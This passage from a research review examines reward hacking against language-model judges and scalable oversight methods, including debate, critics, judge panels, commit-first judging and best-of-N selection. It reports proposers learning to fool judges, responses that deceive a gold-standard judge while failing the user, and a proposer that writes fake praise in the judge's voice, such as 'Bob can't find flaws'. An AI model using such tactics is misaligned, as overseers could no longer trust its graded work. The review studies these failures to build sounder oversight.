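The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers and 96.4% of its right ones. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 - 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, the gap in one of the three runs was about 0.72. Nearly all of the increase came from the judge accepting more of the wrong answers, 90.6% after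 training.

About 70% of the final gap thus existed before any training, because this judge started out accepting almost two thirds of wrong answers. Other judges also tend to be too lenient, though less so. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges' errors, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of competition problems. The same review also describes a judge that was too strict, a specialised mathematics reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

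The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the accuracy. The experiments measure how close training brings the gap to this limit.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, grade-school math, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
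| 8B, grade-school math, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| 4B, harder variants of the math problems, with reasoning | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 4B, factual questions | 89% | 0.11 | -0.04 | Not reported |

Zhou concludes that models are most exposed near the limit of their ability, where they are often wrong. A small gap is weak evidence of a good judge. In the third row, the gap was only nine points because the model was usually right, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

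### Whether a better judge helps

In Zhou's experiment the proposer and the judge were the same model, so their abilities changed together. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate models for the two roles. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 proposers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against frozen judges from several model families. Each of the 12 combinations of proposer and judge had two to four training runs. The judges saw a problem and a solution and answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes".

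Wang wanted to know whether judge hacking depends on the judge's quality or on its lead over the proposer. He measured quality by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the damage he used the fooled fraction

h = (false-positive rate now - false-positive rate at the start)/(1 - false-positive rate at the start)

which is 0 if the judge is no worse than when training began and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. With the 7B Qwen judge and the smaller proposer, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, so h was about 0.37. The depth of hacking is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, and the pace is how soon h reaches a threshold such as 0.5. The table gives seven of the 12 combinations.

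| Judge | Proposer | AUC at the start | Steps until h = 0.5 | Depth | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.99 | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 33% to 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 25 | 0.85 | 33% to 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 44 | 0.67 | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 192 (three of four runs never reached it) | 0.37 | 33% to 33% |
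| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 | 61% to 61% |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was -0.69, with a 95% interval from -0.94 to -0.14. Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply, but size alone is a poor predictor across families, as the 7B and 8B judges in the table show.

Before running the deciding experiments, Wang chose two comparisons to test whether the judge's lead over the proposer sets the pace. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B proposer, in both size and skill, than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B proposer. If the lead set the pace, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, but it reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also suggested that the lead does not set the pace.

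These results favour judge quality as the explanation but aren't conclusive. Wang calculated the lead from the judge's AUC and the proposer's accuracy, so the two explanations share most of their data, and 12 combinations are too few to separate them statistically. The combinations also reuse the same judges and proposers, which makes the interval around -0.69 too narrow. All of them were tested only on grade-school math. Only one judge was smaller than its proposer, and it solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%), so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their proposers.

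None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, so Wang did not see the clear early improvement that appears in Gao and colleagues' curves. A control run with the answer key as the reward raised the larger proposer's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller proposer gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The judge's reward is therefore a good explanation for the larger model's lack of progress, while the smaller one may have needed longer training whatever the reward.

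Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The proposer correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was in setting up the problem in 127, in the arithmetic in 54, and in reading a quantity in 28.

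A judge that reasons before scoring might catch such slips. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without reasoning on general instructions, many of which have no single right answer. A large open-weight model served as the gold standard for training the judges and checking the results. Models trained against judges without reasoning eventually scored high with those judges but low with the gold standard, and using larger judges only delayed this.

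With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores rose as well. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to write responses that failed to do what the user asked but persuaded the gold-standard judge that they were excellent. Reasoning had made the judges harder to deceive, but training still produced responses that deceived them. These responses also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge.

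Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict the results of training against them. On a fixed set of outputs, a 14B judge without reasoning agreed slightly more with the gold standard than a 4B judge with reasoning did, but training against the two had quite different results. The study also shows that an answer key is valuable in such experiments, because a stronger model used as the auditor can be fooled along with the judge.

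### Why several judges share a mistake

Asking several judges helps when their errors are fairly independent, as Voudouris explained about juries. Zhou had judges from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) regrade the 4B model's answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three training runs, this panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after it. The average across the three runs was 65% after training. In the mildest run, the Llama judge alone accepted 57% of wrong answers after training, so the other two judges caught almost none that it had missed.

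If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the later wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The actual figure was higher because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Training directly for the panel's approval raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

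An invented example helps explain why other ways of counting votes don't solve this. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of convincing wrong ones, and that their votes are independent within each type of answer.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Clumsy wrong answers accepted | Convincing wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges accept | 1% | 86% |
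| At least two accept | 10% | 99% |
| At least one accepts | 49% | Over 99.9% |

When half the errors are clumsy and half are convincing, the unanimous panel accepts 43% of them. If training makes all the errors convincing, the panel accepts 86%. Every rule in the table does worse, because training has shifted all the wrong answers into the second column.

Zhou proves this for any monotone rule, meaning one where an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to one shared quality, plausibility, and that none becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises. The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer then can't fall as plausibility rises. If the rule also accepts every answer that all the judges approve, the panel is nearly certain to accept any answer that each judge is nearly certain to accept.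 Weighting the votes or changing the threshold doesn't change this result.

The argument depends on the assumption of a shared quality, and there is independent evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

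Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. Some of the "errors" were disagreements with a majority of human raters on ambiguous sentences, so the figures may not carry over exactly to mathematics. *Decision Models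 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors were also correlated with those of specialised decision models, a different kind of judge.

How much judges' errors overlap still depends on the judges. Wang had a 3B Llama model regrade wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. It rarely accepted answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, but it accepted somewhat more of those that had fooled the two stronger ones. A panel can therefore filter out mistakes peculiar to one member, but it protects less against wrong answers that fool good judges in general.

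### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiments, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's. When it was only told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write "My answer:" and a result first, and could accept only a match, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the proposer's answer in both cases. Zhou ran this comparison on 128 problems, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. Hiding the proposer's answer gave a similar rate on the full test set, where the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

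A bound explains the improvement. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently of the proposer's. It can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself, which requires it to fail the problem. Hence

false-positive rate ≤ 1 - the judge's solving accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on problems that the proposer got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93%, so the limit was 7%. The recompute prompt's 71.9% was ten times that, which means that the judge cannot have been working independently. The answer in front of it had influenced its own.

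Zhou then took the training reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposer's answer. This judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method therefore prevented the inflation, but the proposer's accuracy barely changed.

The conditions were very favourable. The proposer was right about 20% of the time because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems, which is close to having an answer key. In the experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first also had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, against 256 for the ordinary judge, so extra thinking may explain some of the difference. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and research plans.

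### A judge that cannot solve the problem

Critics are supposed to help when the judge is much weaker than the proposer. Elasky and colleagues tested one such pairing on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

Elasky and colleagues did not try commit-first judging, but we can calculate what it could guarantee. Out of 1,000 such puzzles, the proposer would be right on 625 and wrong on 375, and the judge would solve 125. The outcome would depend on which 125 the judge solved.

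| The 125 puzzles the judge solves | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers the bound permits it to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all the puzzles | 78 of 625 | 328 of 375 |
| All among those the proposer failed | 0 of 625 | 250 of 375 |
| All among those the proposer solved | 125 of 625 | All 375 |

With Zhou's judge, the bound ruled out 93% of possible false acceptances. Here it rules out 12.5% if the judge's successes are spread evenly, and none if the judge fails every puzzle the proposer fails. Even in the best case, where the judge solves only puzzles the proposer failed, the bound rules out a third, and the judge accepts no right answers. The real number of false acceptances would probably be much lower than the bound permits, because two models rarely produce the same wrong grid by chance. But correlated errors make such matches more common, and the bound doesn't protect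 against them.

Under an exact-match rule, the judge can accept a right answer only if it has solved the puzzle itself, so it is certain to reject at least 80% of the proposer's correct answers. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they graded models against another model's answers, which overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. A proposer trained on such a reward would learn little about problems the judge can't solve.

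Zhou's programming experiment includes a judge in this position. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a case in which the judge had to write a program that reads durations. The judge's program accepted some malformed inputs and scored 0.667 on hidden tests. In one of two runs, the candidate programs this judge selected settled at exactly the same score.

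If a critic pointed out that the proposer's rule fails on one of the puzzle's examples, such a judge might confirm the failure and reject a wrong grid without solving the puzzle. Zhou describes debate as a separate, complementary mechanism but did not test it.

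## Experiments that add a critic without training the players

Researchers can test a critic by prompting existing models to play the roles, without training them, and comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key. Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. When Khan and colleagues hid the story the questions were about from the judge, a model judge answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without help, while human judges reached 88% and 60%. In their 2024 study of nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and mixed gains on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges moderately weaker than the debaters did slightly better with debate than alone, or no better, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse. Debate looked better when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges caught many more of its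 mistakes when it faced an opponent than when it argued unopposed, though they also rejected more of its correct answers.

### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer judged. The table's macro-F1 scores come from the team's later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The exception is the "critic alone" column, which was calculated from the published counts of how often the critic was right to agree or disagree.

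| Players and judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
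| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The Qwen judge's instructions inflated one of the gains. They told it to distrust the proposer's defence and create its own tests, and in some debates it then invented bugs in working programs. With a simpler prompt, the same judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

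Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. Wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers accepted, fell from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. These are large improvements, but a proposer trained on such verdicts would still find many wrong answers that earn a reward.

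In one case, the critic's advantage over a lone judge is less clear. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Adding a critique almost eliminated those rejections, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from about 40% to 49%. Macro-F1 improved because the first change was much larger. If accepting wrong answers is the worse error in training, as Elasky and colleagues argue, the critique was less helpful than the macro-F1 gain makes it look.

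More text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. The larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did worse.

### When a critique helps

Debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic classified answers more accurately than the judge could alone. In the table, the critic leads the judge by 0.12 to 0.20 in those pairings. Debate failed in the weaker Qwen pairing, where the two are level, and in the gpt-oss pairing, where the critic trails. This comparison predicts success better than the usual argument for a critic, which is that checking is easier than solving. Checking was easier in all five pairings: the players solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of answers correctly.

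With a useful critique, the judge's score rose to about the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues confirmed this pattern by replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model. The larger judge scored 0.80 alone, up from 0.66, but its score after a full debate stayed at 0.84, so most of the critic's contribution was no longer needed. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

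The judge also has to check the criticism. One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated any s of at least n as possible, but the smallest possible sum is 2n - 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem and a trivial case, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it.

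In a gpt-oss debate, the critic found a similar flaw and the judge ignored it. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named this input but misreported the output as 0. In its table of checks, the judge wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The judge had done so in 78–100% of correct verdicts in the three successful pairings. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of these cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%. Apparently these judges checked less because a critic was present. Carro and colleagues likewise found that weaker AI judges, unlike people, did not correct their judgements through debate. No person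 checked Claude Opus's labels, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only correct verdicts. The 35B Qwen judge's recall (another name for the true-positive rate) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected, since answers that mislead a good critic are probably hard to judge. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of what the critic said, despite instructions to check both sides. If so, the experiments measure how good the critic is more than how well a weak judge can use an argument.

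Critics wrongly accused right answers more often on code than on puzzles. These false accusations made up 3.0–10.7% of their decisions on code and 0.8–1.7% on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that this is because a false claim about a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, while a false account of what a program does looks convincing to anyone who isn't running it. In one debate, the critic overlooked a line that reduced a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the same account after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

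### How far five pairings go

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking occurred together in three pairings and were both missing from the other two, so these results can't show whether each is necessary. Model capability or task type could also explain the pattern, since the successful pairings had the most capable models, and both puzzle pairings succeeded while two of the three code pairings failed. The puzzle results are imprecise because they rest on 120 puzzles, and the 95% interval for the Gemini gain runs from 6 to 23 points. The two failures are better established, because the experiments would probably have detected gains above about 3 to 5 points.

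The later write-up adds three pairings on olympiad mathematics and reports that debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight pairings. One of the new gains is for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. Its judge scored 0.750 alone, 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, so debate only recovered the accuracy lost by hearing one side. On mathematics, only the larger Qwen pairing scored higher in debate than its judge did alone, with 0.69 against 0.64.

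Mathematics is also a poor test of criticism when only the final answer counts. Elasky and colleagues reported in the first version of their write-up that models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps, even on recently published problems. A critic that correctly objects to such a step pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict.

Faulty answer keys cause a similar problem. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge alone. The team traced this to errors in the benchmark, and a later review flagged problems in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series that included both its start and end dates, but the correct answer under its test was one day shorter. Players were therefore marked wrong for defending a sensible reading of the task, as was a judge who agreed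 with them.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues' critic could side with the proposer. A commenter on their write-up objected that this made the protocol "just a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, and that oversight research should test opponents with conflicting interests. The researchers agreed that the game was not adversarial, but they had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, which doesn't assign sides either. They plan to train models both in this game and in a zero-sum one.

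They also described how rewards could work in the cooperative version. One player gains and the other loses when they disagree, but if they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise. Without an answer key, though, only the judge can say that both are wrong, so players who agree on a mistake that the judge also accepts would lose nothing.

The objection matters because the judge's score ended up close to the critic's. If the critic is honest and classifies better than the judge, using the critic's verdict directly would be simpler. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the stronger model may be dishonest. The critic had no reason to mislead in these experiments, so they show that it can inform a weak judge when it is honest, but they don't show whether the judge could resist deception.

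The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 exaggerated the gain, because judges tend to score higher on it when they accept and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted as many answers as the real ones. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the random judges' scores differed by 1 point between debate and consultancy, while the real judges' scores differed by 14. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 points in that pairing and by about 11 in both puzzle pairings. Macro-F1 therefore makes the gain look larger, but there is still a gain without it.

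### Selection as a stand-in for training

Better verdicts matter for training only if they lead the proposer to better answers. Researchers can test this without training by sampling many answers, keeping the one the judge scores highest (best-of-N selection), and checking whether it is right.

When Khan and colleagues used selection to make debaters more persuasive, their judge became more accurate, but when they did the same with consultants, the judge became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that choosing the most persuasive of four arguments had no clear effect on accuracy, which they considered a mildly negative sign for training.

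Researchers don't need to repeat the draw to see the effect of stronger selection. Suppose the judge has ranked a pool of N answers, with rank N the best. Someone draws n of them at random, returning each to the pool, and keeps the highest-ranked. The chance that this is the answer with rank r is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that every draw ranks at or below r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. Here is an invented pool of four answers in which the judge's top-ranked answer is wrong.

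| Answer | Judge's score | Chance with n = 1 | Chance with n = 2 | Chance with n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.9 | 25% | 44% | 94% |
| B, right | 0.7 | 25% | 31% | 6% |
| C, right | 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 0.1% |
| D, wrong | 0.2 | 25% | 6% | Almost 0% |

As n rises from 1 to 10, the average score of the selected answer rises from 0.58 to 0.89, but the chance that it is right falls from 50% to 6%. At n = 2, the average score is already 0.72 and the chance of being right is still 50%, so testing only with weak selection can fail to reveal the problem.

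*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. A judge may score right answers higher on average and still give its highest scores to wrong ones. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, with normally distributed scores. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Scores above 2 are equally common in both groups, but above 4 there are about 17 wrong answers for every right one. Choosing the top scorer from a large enough sample will then usually pick a wrong answer. A critic can help if it lowers the scores of these few convincing mistakes, even if it does little to improve the average verdict.

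### Selecting answers and critiques together

The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, used this method in 2026 to imitate training for both players. The players were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes". The critic's instructions forbade it to concede that an answer was right. For each question, the procedure was:

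1. The proposer writes 50 answers, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge scores every pair of answer and critique.
3. For each answer, the researchers average the scores over its critiques, giving more weight to the most damaging ones if they want to imitate a trained critic.
4. They rank the answers by these averages, apply best-of-N selection and check how often the selected answer is right.

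A version with rebuttals adds 20 replies to each critique. That takes more than 52,000 calls to the players' model and costs about $500 per question, so the main experiments cover only 28 questions. They come from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the Lean language). The team chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually got wrong.

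On the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting programs with the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, lowering the win rate and making the selected programs correct more often. On the puzzles, selecting with the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Extra text alone doesn't explain debate's benefit on code and puzzles. When the team let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, its answers improved, but debate still did better. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. The patterns were broadly similar when the team used other models as players and judge, and when it tested 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet could solve some of the time.

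Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy. The invented pool above suggests one reason. Suppose the critic writes two critiques of answer A. A vague one leaves A's score at 0.8 and one with a real counterexample cuts it to 0.1, for an average of 0.45. If the other scores don't change, A now ranks below both right answers, and best-of-ten selection finds a right answer 99.9% of the time. Always using the more damaging critique would lower A's score further but would not improve the result.

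In this procedure, even an "unoptimised" critic contributes the average of 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments separated the effect of averaging from the effect of favouring the harshest critiques. Averaging helped a great deal, but favouring the harshest critiques helped little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Part of the critic's apparent benefit may come from sampling many critiques. A training run with one critique per answer would get a noisier reward, although some of the noise would cancel out over many updates.

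A trained critic could still be useful, even though the experiment detected no gain. Stronger selection concentrates the estimate on a few critiques, so the uncertainty grows along with any effect. Some questions also had little room for improvement once the critic was added. Arcadia Alignment describes its result as inconclusive and suggests using harder questions or stronger selection of answers.

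Results for individual questions were more varied. Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critiques contained counterexamples. One question was about the average number of steps a random walk from the centre of a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. For a star with two arms of length one, the proposer's formula gives 6. In the weaker critique, the critic also calculated 6 and conceded that the answers matched, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In the stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 and called the formula broken, which reduced the score to zero.

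The correct number is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge was right to reject the formula but did not detect the error in the counterexample, and a similar miscalculation could just as easily have led it to reject a correct formula. On another question, no critique contained a working counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critiques lowered accuracy.

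### Why rebuttals helped in only one study

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the proposer should get to answer the critic.

| | Elasky and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's role | May agree with the answer | Must attack every answer |
| Rebuttals | Two rounds, with both players speaking at once | One reply by the proposer |
| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Answers in one word |
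| Measure | How well the judge sorts answers | How often the selected answer is right |
| Effect of rebuttals | None on macro-F1 in the successful pairings | Higher accuracy on code and puzzles, lower on Lean proofs |

In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict on 94–99% of questions. The smallest Qwen judge did switch 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way after rebuttals, but it became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

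The critic's instructions are probably the main reason for the difference. In the successful pairings, the critic disputed only about 1–5% of right answers, so the proposer rarely had a false accusation to answer. Arcadia Alignment's critic attacked every right answer. When a critic attacks a right answer, a rebuttal can restore its score, but a wrong answer with a real flaw is harder to defend. Running Elasky and colleagues' protocol with a critic that must always attack would test this explanation.

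The choice of measure may matter too. If a rebuttal raises a right answer's score from 0.6 to 0.7, the verdict stays the same, so macro-F1 doesn't change. But the right answer may now outscore a wrong one at 0.65 and be selected instead. Differences between the judges seem less important, at least on code. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before scoring, the results barely changed, except that the judge was more accurate when working alone.

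On the Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. The judge had to predict whether a proof would pass Lean's checker without running the checker. A proposer can easily assert that a lemma exists or that a command finishes the proof, and a judge can't easily confirm either by reading. That may be why rebuttals helped wrong proofs more than right ones here. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that, in actual training, rebuttals helped more when the judge was weaker.

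### What these tests leave out about long training

Selection works on each question separately, but a model in training can learn a habit on one question, such as using a confident phrase that makes the judge skip its checks, and repeat it on thousands of others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such general tricks.

Selection also shifts outputs only a short way from the model's usual behaviour. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between selected and ordinary outputs is at most log n - (n - 1)/n. That is 1.4 for the best of ten, 2.0 for the best of twenty and only 5.9 for the best of a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can eventually lead a model to write often what it would almost never have written before.

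Arcadia Alignment expects the relation between win rate and accuracy to carry over to training better than the accuracy figures themselves. This has some support from Gao and colleagues, who found that the judge's score and the true score were related in similar ways under selection and reinforcement learning. But they studied one model against one judge, and Arcadia Alignment concedes that the correspondence is less clear with two players.

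The team also considers success under selection necessary, but not sufficient, for success in training. "Necessary" may be too strong, because training could teach a critic to find counterexamples that appear in none of its first 50 attempts, or teach a proposer to write answers that are easier to check. A failed selection test is a reason for doubt, but training could still help.

The critic's advantage can also change after an experiment has measured it. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the advantage on a small set of labelled answers before using debate to assign rewards. In a zero-sum game, however, training rewards the critic for winning, and a critic that wins more often may classify answers no better than before. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the models they tested had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending falsehoods. Anyone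 who trains the players would need to repeat the measurement as the players' behaviour changes, labelling the new answers each time.

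## A training run in which the critic kept the judge accurate

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. The judge was the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation.

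When the judge solved the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The players' model started slightly below that level and surpassed the judge early in training. This setup imitates a future in which developers use each generation of models to grade the next.

The researchers compared debate with two kinds of single-player training. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other (RLVR), an answer checker replaced the judge, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training with a judge's rewards could achieve.

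### From solution to weight update

In the game with one critique, a training step runs as follows:

1. For each problem, the training program picks one of the two turns at random, the solution or the critique.
2. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions and then, as critic, one critique of each. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it.
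3. The judge votes eight times on every exchange, and the players split the reward accordingly.
4. The program applies penalties. A critique over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a solution without a final answer in the required format gets a negative reward.
5. The program updates the model's weights, using only the responses at the chosen turn. Solutions and critiques in the same batch change the same weights.

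The algorithm is proprietary, but such methods generally make a response more likely if its reward is above the average for responses to the same problem. Suppose four solutions get 8, 6, 3 and 1 out of eight votes each. Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125, with an average of about 0.56, so the update favours the first two. If the third solution was correct but lost votes because of a misleading critique, the update discourages a correct answer. Random errors like this tend to cancel out over many updates, but a mistake the judge makes every time does not.

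The critic learns in the same way. Suppose it writes four critiques of a correct solution, and three win no votes while the fourth wins six. The update then favours the fourth, the only one that misled the judge.

### Accuracy that lasts

When the judge worked alone, its MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising after its validation accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Under debate, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. The proposer's accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

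Without a critic to oppose it, the proposer learned to write remarks into its solutions in the name of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. For example, the faulty solution to the problem about the secretary's letters reaches 128 and then continues with a long series of invented assessments, including "Bob can't find flaws", although that run had no critic. During training, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

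Late in debate training, the proposer showed none of this impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate with one critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
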